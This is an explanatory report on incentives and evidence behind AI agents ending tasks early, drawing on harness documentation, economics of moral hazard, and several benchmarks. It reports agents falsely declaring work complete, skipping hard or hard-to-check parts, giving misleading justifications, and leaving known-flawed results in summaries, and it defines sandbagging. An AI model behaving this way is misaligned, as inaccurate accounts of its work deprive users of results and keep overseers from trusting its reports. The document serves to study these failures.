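# Incentives that lead AI agents to stop short of full effort on tasks

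## What does it mean for an AI agent to stop short of full effort?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Agents write and repair software, run experiments and gather information, and one run can last from a few seconds to many hours. Few people watch every step. The person who set the task usually sees the result and the agent's account of it, and the agent can report that the job is finished when part of the work is missing. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can keep building on their own earlier code, failing agents typically stopped with time to spare, and many reported success. Agents may stop early because of the model's training, the software around the model, or the prices and settings that a company has chosen.

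### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, which it reads and writes in tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, manages its memory and determines when a run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message for the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and the harness then returns control to the user.

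A developer can also set a budget, which caps the time, tokens or actions a task may use. Anthropic's documentation for building agents on its Claude models, *How the agent loop works*, describes caps on steps and on dollars spent. Neither cap applies by default, so the run lasts until the model ends it.

An agent's closing message ends the loop whether or not the work is complete. GitHub's documentation for its command-line agent therefore distinguishes the signal that fires when the loop has ended from a less dependable one that fires when the model treats the task as done. Neither signal is a verifier, which is a test or program separate from the agent that determines whether the work meets the requirements.

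Late steps in a run cost more than early ones, because each call to the model includes the whole history of the run. If a run begins with *p* tokens of instructions and each step adds *k* more, then over *N* steps the model reads *Np* + *kN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens. With 10,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 added per step, twenty steps come to 580,000 tokens and forty steps to 1,960,000. The companies that run the models and sell access to them reduce this growth by storing the computation for the part of the text that has not changed. Bolin writes that when this works, the cost of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared quick and thorough runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on coding tasks that it solved either way. The thorough runs made about twice as many calls to the model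 (28.4 against 14.7 on average), but their input tokens still cost more than three times as much ($0.60 against $0.17).

The provider pays for the computing. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model, as Hallie explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). The user waits for the result and pays in one of two ways. Under metered use, the normal arrangement for software developers, the user pays for each token, including the reasoning tokens the model writes to think before it acts, which the user often cannot read. Under a flat-rate subscription, the user pays a fixed monthly fee and may work up to a usage limit. Anthropic counts that limit in tokens on its consumer site, so a thorough run leaves less for the next one. Whether the provider earns or loses money on an extra step depends on the arrangement.

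Long runs are also constrained by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. When the history approaches this limit, the harness performs compaction, which replaces older material with a summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive compaction. An agent several hours into a job may therefore be working from a summary that omits one of the original requirements.

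Many products also have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. The harness sends the chosen level to the model along with the request, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each level. Hallie stresses that the setting affects not only how long the model thinks but also how many files the agent reads, how much it checks, and how far it continues with a long task before returning to the user. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget, so two runs at the same level can use very different numbers of tokens.

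### What counts as a shortfall

A shortfall is the work that a task called for and that the agent could have done within its budget, but didn't do. Suppose an agent is asked to convert all 100 functions in a code base to a new method. It could convert 90 within its budget, but it converts 60. The shortfall is 30 functions. The other 10 don't count because the agent couldn't have converted them within its budget.

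*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a real case of this kind. The author asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, to convert a Python code base to async, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The author also asked for points where someone could interrupt the program, and the model's own plan included tests. The agent wrote async versions of most functions and ended the run, but the program still used the old versions. The agent had not added the interruption points or tested anything. In its report, it said it had kept the old code for backward compatibility.

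An early stop is a run that the agent itself ends with budget left. An agent can stop early without claiming success. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that wrote down a hypothesis, announced after about 65 seconds that it was ready for the next instruction, and ran no experiment. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) describes starting a long task before bed and finding in the morning that the agent had stopped within two minutes to ask what to name a branch, a separate line of changes to the code.

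The async conversion also shows an agent skipping the hard parts. Adding a second version of a function is safe because nothing depends on it yet, but switching the program over to the new version can break it. Redwood Research's author found that when Opus 4.5 left out parts of a large task, they were typically parts that it was more likely to get wrong and that a program could not easily check.

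An agent can attempt every task on its list and still fall short by thinking too little about each one. In a code conversion, it might change a function without checking which other functions call it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, is more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early, when it works from a long agent prompt at the low effort setting.

Accepting a low standard is harder to notice, because the agent does some checking. In the async case, the existing tests all passed, but only because they still ran the old code. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can install and run the software behind research papers. In some of its failed runs, the agent never used the program for its actual purpose, and its last check only confirmed that the program's components loaded or that its help text appeared.

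A false finish is an early stop in which the agent treats the task as complete although a check shows that it is not. In the async case, a simple check showed that the program still ran the old code. When the author asked the agent whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. So the information was available to the agent when it wrote its report, though this does not show that the agent used it then.

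### Inability, sensible stopping and hidden ability

Unfinished code looks the same whether the agent could not do the rest or did not try. Hallie's rule of thumb is that users need a more capable model if the model had the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. If it skipped a file, did not run the tests or abandoned a conversion partway, they should raise the effort setting. A firmer test is to run the same model on the same task again with more effort or with an instruction to continue. If it then finishes, it was able to do the task. One rerun is weak evidence, though, because results vary by chance, and Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes failed at high effort on tasks they had solved at low effort. The async case is ambiguous because the agent again left some of the old versions in place after being explicitly told to remove them, and the author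 regards the episode as a mixture of poor ability and poor motivation.

Stopping can also be the right decision. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of when it is. Another step is worth taking if π × μ is greater than *c*, where π is the chance that the step improves the result, μ is the expected size of the improvement if there is one, and *c* is the value of the resources the step uses. With a 10% chance of gaining 20 points, the expected gain is 2 points, so a step that uses resources worth 1 point is worth taking. If the chance is the same but only 5 points remain to gain, the expected gain is at most half a point and the agent should stop. The model assumes that improvements become no more likely as a run goes on, and that their expected size depends on headroom, the gap between the current score and the highest score the task allows. Under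 those assumptions, once a step would not be worth taking even immediately after an improvement, no later step will be.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether real stops were sensible by comparing runs of the same model on the same task that had nearly the same score when one of them stopped. The runs that kept working gained several more points out of 100 on average, so the agents had stopped while they could still improve their scores. Agents can also work too long, so more effort does not always mean a better result. *Termination Lag* (2026) examines coding agents that continue after their fix is already correct, and cites work showing that later edits can destroy a correct fix.

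The formula doesn't specify whose cost *c* is. A user who needs a whole code base converted may value the last functions far more than the price of the tokens, while a provider that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing and earns nothing extra if the agent finishes. Stopping early can therefore save the provider money but leave the user without the result they needed. The definition of a shortfall reflects the user's interests because it starts from what the task called for.

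Sandbagging is when an agent deliberately performs worse than it can to hide its ability, for instance on a test whose result might lead its developer to restrict it. A drop in performance that depended on whether the agent was being tested, and on the consequences of the test, would suggest sandbagging, whereas an ordinary shortfall depends on how long the task is and how hard it is to check. The agent's reasoning, where someone can read it, might also mention the aim of hiding its ability. Sandbagging is a poor explanation for an agent falsely reporting that it has finished a task, because the false report makes the agent look more successful than it was. The Redwood Research essay argues that the behaviour it describes was probably not intentional sabotage, and attributes it to habits from training that favour the appearance of success.

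### Where the level of effort comes from

Four parts of the system determine how much work an agent does. The first is the provider, which sets prices and usage limits and may route each request to a cheap or an expensive model. The second is the product's defaults, which matter because many users never change them. A request to Claude Opus 5.5 that doesn't specify an effort level runs at medium, whereas earlier Opus models defaulted to high. If a developer doesn't specify a model in Anthropic's agent software, the default depends partly on the subscription. The third is the model's trained habits, including when it treats a job as done. The fourth is the harness, which can accept or reject the model's closing message. For example, a stop hook is a rule that runs when the agent tries to end and can send it back to work.

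Any of these could produce the half-finished conversion. A cheaper model may have handled the request, the default effort setting may have been too low for a job of that size, the model may have learned to avoid risky changes, or the harness may have accepted the first message without a tool call. Investigators can find the cause by changing one part and keeping the rest fixed, as Sun and colleagues did when they varied the effort setting but kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same. This method is hard to apply to routing, because outsiders cannot hold the choice of model fixed when the provider does not disclose it.

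### Moral hazard and credence goods

A mechanic who is paid a fixed price to inspect four brakes can save time by inspecting only two if the driver can't see the work. Economists call this temptation moral hazard. The Nobel Prize's *Contract theory* (2016), a summary for lay readers, traces it to a conflict of interests combined with actions that nobody can fully observe. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) analyzed a machine repairer whose effort determines how long the machine is likely to run. When the owner sees only the time until the next breakdown, the repairer's effort in Holmstrom's numerical example falls from 1 to ½, even under the best contract available. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of hidden action from adverse selection, in which the buyer doesn't know what type of worker is on offer. The user of an AI agent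 faces both problems, since low effort and inability can look alike, and an incentive to do less doesn't prove that the agent did less.

A repair is also a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it was needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways this can go wrong. The garage may do too little (undertreatment), replace an engine that needed only an adjustment (overtreatment), or make the adjustment and charge for the engine (overcharging). Sun and colleagues apply the idea to reasoning effort, since the user cannot tell from a successful run whether a cheaper one would also have succeeded. A provider overcharges when it reports more tokens than the model produced, a problem that *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses. A shortfall corresponds to undertreatment,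 but it can be harder to notice than a noise the garage failed to fix, because the half-converted program ran as before and passed its old tests.

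## How often do agents stop before the work is done, and would more work have helped?

A user who sees only the finished result can't tell how much better it might have been. Some benchmarks give an agent hours to work on a task and score each version it submits, so researchers can compare its score when it stopped with the scores of other runs on the same task.

Zheng and colleagues analysed two benchmarks of this kind. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up software, solving puzzles and developing machine-learning models. Each task has a budget of 2 to 12 hours, most often 2. Seven models attempted each task three times in the same harness, and 665 of the 756 runs left a complete record. FrontierSWE has 34 software-engineering tasks with a limit of 20 hours, and its public data cover 1,517 runs by nine models.

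### How often runs end early

On AutoLab, the agent itself ended 66% of the runs, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the deadline, after a median of 53% of the time allowed. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, so some of these early endings could be technical failures. Most look deliberate, because 98.5% came soon after the agent submitted work for grading.

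In the AutoLab records, agents that ended their own runs claimed in 86.7% of their closing messages that the work was complete. In about a quarter of the messages, they claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. They mentioned the time in only 3.4%, and agents checked the clock in only about 10% of all runs.

In about 11% of the stops, the agent hadn't decided to finish. It announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text so that nothing ran, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. The harness treated these mistakes the same way as a finished job.

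Most AutoLab tasks reward a better score instead of a simple pass, so an agent can truthfully say it has completed a task even when it could still improve the work. Another run of the same model on the same task went on to overtake the run that stopped after 46% of ordinary completion claims, 24% of claims to have reached an optimum or a limit, and 66% of accidental stops. The agents' claims are therefore some evidence of whether useful work remained, but they are often wrong.

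Agents tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best score 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. On FrontierSWE the figures were 30% and 44%. Once Zheng and colleagues controlled for time since the last submission, neither recent progress nor the current score predicted when an agent would stop. Agents on FrontierSWE were 7 percentage points more likely to stop after a submission that passed the median final score of other models, which hints at a "good enough" standard, but there was no clear effect on AutoLab.

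### Which models keep working

The seven models on AutoLab differed widely in how long they worked. The table also gives the points each model gained after the first 5% of the budget, per unit of time allowed and per unit of time worked.

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median share of budget used | Gain per budget allowed | Gain per budget worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
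| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the least relative to the time they were allowed, but the most relative to the time they used. Their high rate of improvement is partly an artefact of stopping early, because the first improvements on a task are usually the easiest. But when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same stretch, from 5% to 20% of the budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third. Because both models stopped early, a ranking by final score understates how well they work.

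The FrontierSWE runs used a later set of models: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, Muse Spark 1.2, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The share of runs that ended early ranged from 38% to 100%, depending on the model.

### Whether the stopped agents could have improved

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much agents lost by stopping early by comparing them with similar runs that kept going. Suppose that two runs of the same model on the same task both have about 60 points out of 100 after 40 minutes. One agent stops there, and the other continues and finishes with 66, so the first agent could have gained an estimated 6 points. Across all the early endings that had a match within 5 points, the runs that kept working gained a further 4.8 points on AutoLab (95% interval 2.2 to 7.7) and 7.2 on FrontierSWE (4.6 to 9.3) by the deadline.

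The comparison holds the model, task, elapsed time and score nearly constant, so a weaker model or a harder task can't explain the difference. The main objection is that the agent that continued may have had a promising idea, while the one that stopped may have run out of ideas. Zheng and colleagues partly addressed this on AutoLab by also matching runs on recent progress and time since the last improvement. The estimated loss rose to 8.4 points, although with fewer matches the interval was wide (1.8 to 13.8). Neither benchmark includes runs in which someone made a stopped agent continue, which would directly test whether more work helps.

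A third benchmark, EdgeBench, comes closer to testing whether more work would have helped, because its harness doesn't accept an agent's attempt to stop. Of each model's gain between hours 2 and 12, 31–43% came after hour 6. The published figures show that long runs can remain productive, but they are averages over many tasks, so they don't show how much an agent gained after it had tried to stop.

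Progress does slow down, however. On AutoLab, runs still working between 10% and 35% of the budget were gaining points at a rate that would add 98 over a full budget. In the last 40% of the budget, the rate was about 20. An agent that stops a two-hour task at the median stopping point saves roughly 80 minutes of computing, and a user might reasonably decide that 5 more points aren't worth that.

### When another step is worth its cost

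Under Zheng and colleagues' stopping rule, another step is worth taking if the chance of an improvement, multiplied by its expected size, outweighs the time the step takes. A failed step loses only that time, because the agent keeps its best score. The chance of an improvement stays the same or falls the longer the agent goes without one, but a new improvement can restore some of the loss. The expected size depends on how much room is left to improve. In their tests, Zheng and colleagues measured that room against a score that only a quarter of other models' runs exceeded, not against the highest score the task allows.

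Suppose that a step costs 0.5 points and that an improvement, when it comes, closes half of the headroom on average. The chance of an improvement is 20% if the agent has just made one, and 10% after a long dry spell. The expected gain from the next step, before its cost, is then:

| Headroom | Just after an improvement | After a long dry spell | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | Stop |
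| 8 points | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | Depends on recent progress |
| 30 points | 0.2 × 15 = 3.0 | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 | Continue |

With 4 points of headroom, the agent should stop even if it has just improved. The headroom can only shrink and the chance of improvement can't rise above 20%, so no later step will be worth 0.5 points either. With 30 points, the agent should continue even after a long period without improvement, because stopping would forgo a net gain of at least 1 point. Recent progress can change the decision only in the middle case, where the agent should continue if it has just improved. If it hasn't improved recently, the next step's expected gain is below 0.5 points, but an improvement would also raise the chance of another one, so the model doesn't determine whether the agent should stop.

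Both assumptions fit the data reasonably well. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of another by 8% on AutoLab, which could be chance, and by 26% on FrontierSWE. The time since the last improvement did not detectably affect the size of the next one, but headroom did. When a run was 10 points behind other runs of the same model, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. In one AutoLab task, two runs of GLM-5.2 had each gone about a tenth of the budget without progress. The run with 65 points later gained 22.7 more, while the run with 91 gained 1.0.

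An agent that stops whenever it has submitted something ignores headroom, so it is as likely to stop with 30 points left to gain as with 4. But an agent may not know its headroom, which depends on scores from other runs, so stopping early may have seemed sensible at the time even if it looks wasteful in hindsight.

### Restarting an agent that quits

Because the benchmarks had scored intermediate submissions, Zheng and colleagues could calculate how other rules for ending a run would have performed. One rule was to start a new run whenever an agent quit. To simulate it, they filled the time left after a recorded run with another recorded run of the same model on the same task, and kept the best score from either. For example, if an agent quit a two-hour task after 40 minutes with 60 points, a second run got the remaining 80 minutes, and its score counted if it was above 60.

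This rule raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The models that stopped earliest gained the most, with GPT-5.5 gaining 13.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gaining 7.3 on AutoLab. The restarts used additional working time equal to 26% of a task's budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. Zheng and colleagues also compared restarting with dividing the same working time between two shorter runs. Restarting did about as well on AutoLab and 9.6 points better on FrontierSWE. A second attempt also benefits from luck, because the rule keeps the better of two results. The replay therefore shows that the unused time could have produced better results for the user, but not that the first agent would have used it well.

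Restarting an agent that is still working is usually a mistake. A rule that restarted runs only after the agent quit scored 4.6 points higher on AutoLab and 11.5 points higher on FrontierSWE than one that also restarted runs after a fifth of the budget passed without improvement. A fresh run has to redo everything the old one had done, and a stalled run may still have a lot of room to improve.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a rule based on their stopping model, which ended a run when the expected gain no longer justified the time. Given half the full budget on average, it beat the best of the simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. On AutoLab it helped DeepSeek V4 Pro by far the most (14.2 points), because that model often kept working after its progress had slowed. It made almost no difference for the models that already stopped early. Unlike DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5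 would have benefited from more effort.

### False claims of completion

A claim of completion is easier to test when the task has a fixed list of requirements. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases based on the real work of patient advocates, who help people get care. In one case, a patient needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which insurer pays, get a prescription, order the walker and get the patient's permission before sharing any records. Software checks every action, so the grade doesn't depend on an AI's opinion of the transcript. The agent may take up to 150 actions and can always see how many remain.

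Fourteen models each attempted every case three times. They failed to reach all the required outcomes in 1,053 of 1,974 runs. In 744 of those failures (71%), the agent declared the case finished while required work remained. It ran out of actions in only 219. Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had carried out any operation.

Persistence again varied by model. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit. Muse Spark 1.2 reached the limit in a third of its runs, and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, did so in more than half. Working longer didn't guarantee success. Inkling took the most steps of any model but achieved the required outcomes least often, in 8% of its runs. Claude Opus 5 achieved them most often, in 82% of its runs, with 71 steps per case.

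Reviewers who didn't know the model or the grade read each agent's final summary. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88% of the time, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, were correct 30% of the time. These figures are approximate because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify a summary (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The 32% also excludes the many summaries that described some of the work as done and some as open, which may be honest reports of unfinished cases.

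Many of these agents may not have known what was missing. The software gave them the patient's request and a record of what they had found, but not the list of required outcomes. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this by giving two models a verified sequence of steps. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. The models could do the work once they knew the steps, so their main difficulty was finding them.

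This makes it hard to tell how many of the 744 early finishes were shortfalls. An agent with 100 actions left could have called another clinic or asked the patient another question, and sometimes that would have revealed the missing step. But nobody made the stopped agents continue, and Vasudevan and colleagues doubt that raising the action limit would help models that already leave much of it unused.

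Other tests give very different rates. Vasudevan and colleagues cite work by Laksh Advani on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent wrongly reported success in 45–48% of failures in the parts where only the agent could act, but in 3% of failures in the part where the customer could act too. This may be because a customer who can see that the problem remains is likely to tell the agent.

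### When time runs out first

Early stopping was much less common in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 46 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a program that analyses satellite images. A hidden grader scores each part of a task from 0 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average of those scores. Seventeen models had 90 minutes per task, and only 6.4% of runs reached a reward of 0.95, the paper's threshold for a solved task.

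Li and colleagues classified the endings of 660 unsolved runs. In 518 of them (79%) the agent was still working when time ran out, and in 124 (19%) it stopped by itself. The remaining 3% were technical errors. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in BABA-Bench, probably mainly because the budget was smaller relative to the work. They adjusted the tasks until they were hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro to finish in 90 minutes, so most agents still had obvious work to do at the end. GPT-5.5's use of time supports this explanation. It averaged 73 minutes per task here, but on AutoLab it used a median of 21% of the budget, which is only 25 minutes of a two-hour task. The harness and the tasks differed too, but a model evidently doesn't always stop after the same length of time.

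Li and colleagues use the term "false finish" only for an agent that stops by itself with a reward of at least 0.75 but below the passing mark. They found 14 false finishes. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped with a reward of 0.92 on a database task, and seven different models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87 on the same legal task with about 20 minutes left. The count excludes agents that wrongly considered a task complete at a reward below 0.75, so it would be higher under a broader definition.

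The seven stops on one task suggest that the models shared a blind spot. The visible tests in this benchmark cover only simple examples, while most of the reward depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields or missing values. An agent that had passed every visible test had no error message to work on, so it would have had to invent difficult cases itself, and it had 20 minutes to do so.

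In runs that agents ended themselves, average reward ranged from 0.11 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code. Kimi K2.6 therefore stopped with most of the work undone, while its successor typically stopped about halfway through.

### Unfinished research

In scientific research, nobody can give the agent a complete list of requirements in advance. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers 800 runs, in which eight models each worked on 100 research tasks for up to four hours per task. An AI judge read the logs, code and reports from every run and labelled the failures. It found premature termination, which the researchers define as giving up at the first sign of difficulty, in 129 runs (16%).

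Claude Sonnet 5 stopped prematurely in 6 of its 100 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 7, GLM-5.2 in 9, MiniMax M3 in 10, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 13, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 17, Qwen3.7-Max in 23 and GPT-5 mini in 44. The two Claude models had the lowest counts, but the harness may account for some of the difference. Six of the models, including both Claude models, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, while GPT-5 mini ran in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some agents stopped because they were short of time or tokens. The judge's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but there is no separate figure for premature termination, and the researchers have less confidence in these labels than in labels based on a concrete file.

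Some agents stopped because they misunderstood their situation. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max started a forecasting program in the background, said it would check the results when they were ready and asked what the user would like to do next, although no user was present. The harness treated the question as the end of the run and shut the program down before the agent had recorded any result.

Much more often, agents found a serious flaw in their work and submitted it anyway, which the judge recorded in 660 of the 800 runs. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network and reported that the simple method was 22.4% better. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its own review that the main finding was "uninterpretable". A small amount of further work would clearly have helped, and the agent had already identified it. It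 could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison that needed one line of code. It did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the opening summary.

Agents also spent effort on the wrong part of a task. One agent was scored on its average across six problems. It correctly noted that one problem, with a score of −12.1, was dragging down the average. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent switched to a problem it was already doing well on and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by only 0.07, while halving the deficit on the worst problem would have raised it by about 1 point. The agent believed it lacked the data to do better on the worst problem, so its choice may have reflected a limit of ability and not only a preference for easier work.

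### Newer models and the question of motive

These results don't show whether early stopping is becoming less common. The benchmarks differ in their tasks, budgets and harnesses, so the 66% on AutoLab can't be compared directly with the 77% on FrontierSWE, which used newer models. Comparisons within a benchmark are more informative. Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at a later stage than Kimi K2.6, and Claude Opus 5 made more accurate claims than Claude Haiku 4.5. But Kimi K2.7 Code is a specialist coding model and Opus 5 is much larger than Haiku 4.5, so neither pair isolates the effect of a newer generation. None of the five benchmarks with results for individual models included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

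Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often knowingly made false statements when instructed to. This differs from an agent wrongly reporting that it has finished, though a model's willingness to make false statements could affect both. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging.

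The benchmarks provide even less evidence about motive. None of these researchers varied the provider's earnings or the cost of computing, so their results can't show whether either affected when agents stopped. The agents also don't appear to have been weighing how long they took, since those on AutoLab seldom checked the clock. In BABA-Bench, runs that reached the right outcome but broke a rule on the way, such as by sharing records without permission, were longer than the valid ones (80 steps against 56). Even when Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same case, the rule-breaking run took 6 more steps on average. If the agents had been skipping permissions to save effort, those runs should have been shorter.

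A provider's incentives could still have shaped these agents without appearing in their messages. If training had rewarded a model for short runs, or for work that merely looked finished, as Redwood Research's essay suggests, the model could stop after a submission out of habit, without calculating the cost at the time.

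## Does a higher effort setting produce better work?

A user who suspects that an agent stopped too soon can raise its effort setting and run the task again. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of the setting by running eight models on the same tasks at up to five levels, from "none", which turns reasoning off, to "xhigh" or "max". Two of their four benchmarks consist of questions that a model answers in a single reply: AIME 2026, with 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level science questions. The other two test agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. SWE-Bench Pro tasks require changes to real code bases, and the researchers used only 44 of them because of the cost.

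### How many tasks each setting solves

On the question benchmarks, higher effort nearly always raised scores. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, got 75.7% of its AIME attempts right at low effort and 96.7% at xhigh. The results for agents were less consistent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at each model's lowest setting that uses reasoning and at the highest setting tested.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, lowest | Terminal-Bench, highest | SWE-Bench Pro, lowest | SWE-Bench Pro, highest |
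|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.4 | 70.8 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65.2 | 74.2 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4 | 82.0 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Inkling | 31.5 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 | 69.7 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

The highest setting solved more tasks in 11 of the 16 comparisons, the same number in two and fewer in three. The SWE-Bench Pro figures are uncertain by about plus or minus 14 points because they come from 44 tasks. That benchmark's scoring also puts high effort at a disadvantage, because a correct fix that costs more than $5 counts as a failure.

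Total scores don't show how many tasks a model solved at a lower effort setting but failed at a higher one. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Every model failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest.

These losses could be due to chance rather than extra thinking, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting. If a model had an 80% chance of solving a task at any setting, it would succeed at low effort and fail at high effort 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). If high and xhigh were equally good for GPT-5.6-sol, a split at least as uneven as five against eight would occur more than half the time.

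Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on public results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at every increase in effort, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 going from high to xhigh. They found that such losses occur about as often as expected by chance. Even with four runs, luck still affects the results on hard tasks. If the chance of success is 20% at both settings, at least one of four low-effort runs will succeed 59% of the time and all four high-effort runs will fail 41% of the time, so the task will look "lost" in about 24% of comparisons. For a user who gets one run, a higher setting improves the odds on average but doesn't guarantee a better result.

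Costs also vary between settings that are supposed to be identical. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the AIME problems with effort set to high and with no effort setting, which also means high according to Anthropic's documentation. The explicit setting cost about 15% more per call, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Small cost differences between effort levels may therefore mean little.

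### When extra effort is wasted, and when it is needed

To measure how much users pay for unneeded effort, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting. The most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The increase was usually smaller for agents. On Terminal-Bench, the cost rose 2.5 times from low to xhigh for GPT-5.6-sol and 3 times for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Adding the user's waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, brought the xhigh cost to $4.62, assuming the user does nothing else while the model writes.

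Hallie writes that Claude generally won't inflate its usage on simple tasks at higher effort. The threefold increase for Claude Sonnet 5 is hard to reconcile with that claim, though a task a model can solve at every setting isn't necessarily simple. Anthropic is more cautious about its newer Claude Fable 5.2, advising developers that high effort provides most of the gain in capability and that "max" often adds only a little.

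Turning reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on low. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the total cost was 4.6 times as high with no reasoning. Turning reasoning off saved the cost of reasoning tokens, but each extra call resent the growing history to the model. Low effort can also use more tokens per solved task than medium effort if it leads to more failures. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of tool use, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium, including tokens from failed attempts.

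In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) varied the wording of the user's instructions and found examples of both wasted and necessary effort. They work at PointFive, which sells cost-optimisation software, so they have a commercial interest in finding waste. In their 24 coding tasks, the runs with the most redundant checking cost 18 times as much as the median run with none, and succeeded no more often. One agent reran a test suite six times after it had passed. But on a task with an ambiguous description, three of five runs failed when the agent was told to stop early, because it didn't read a file in the code base that contained the requirements. All five runs passed without that instruction.

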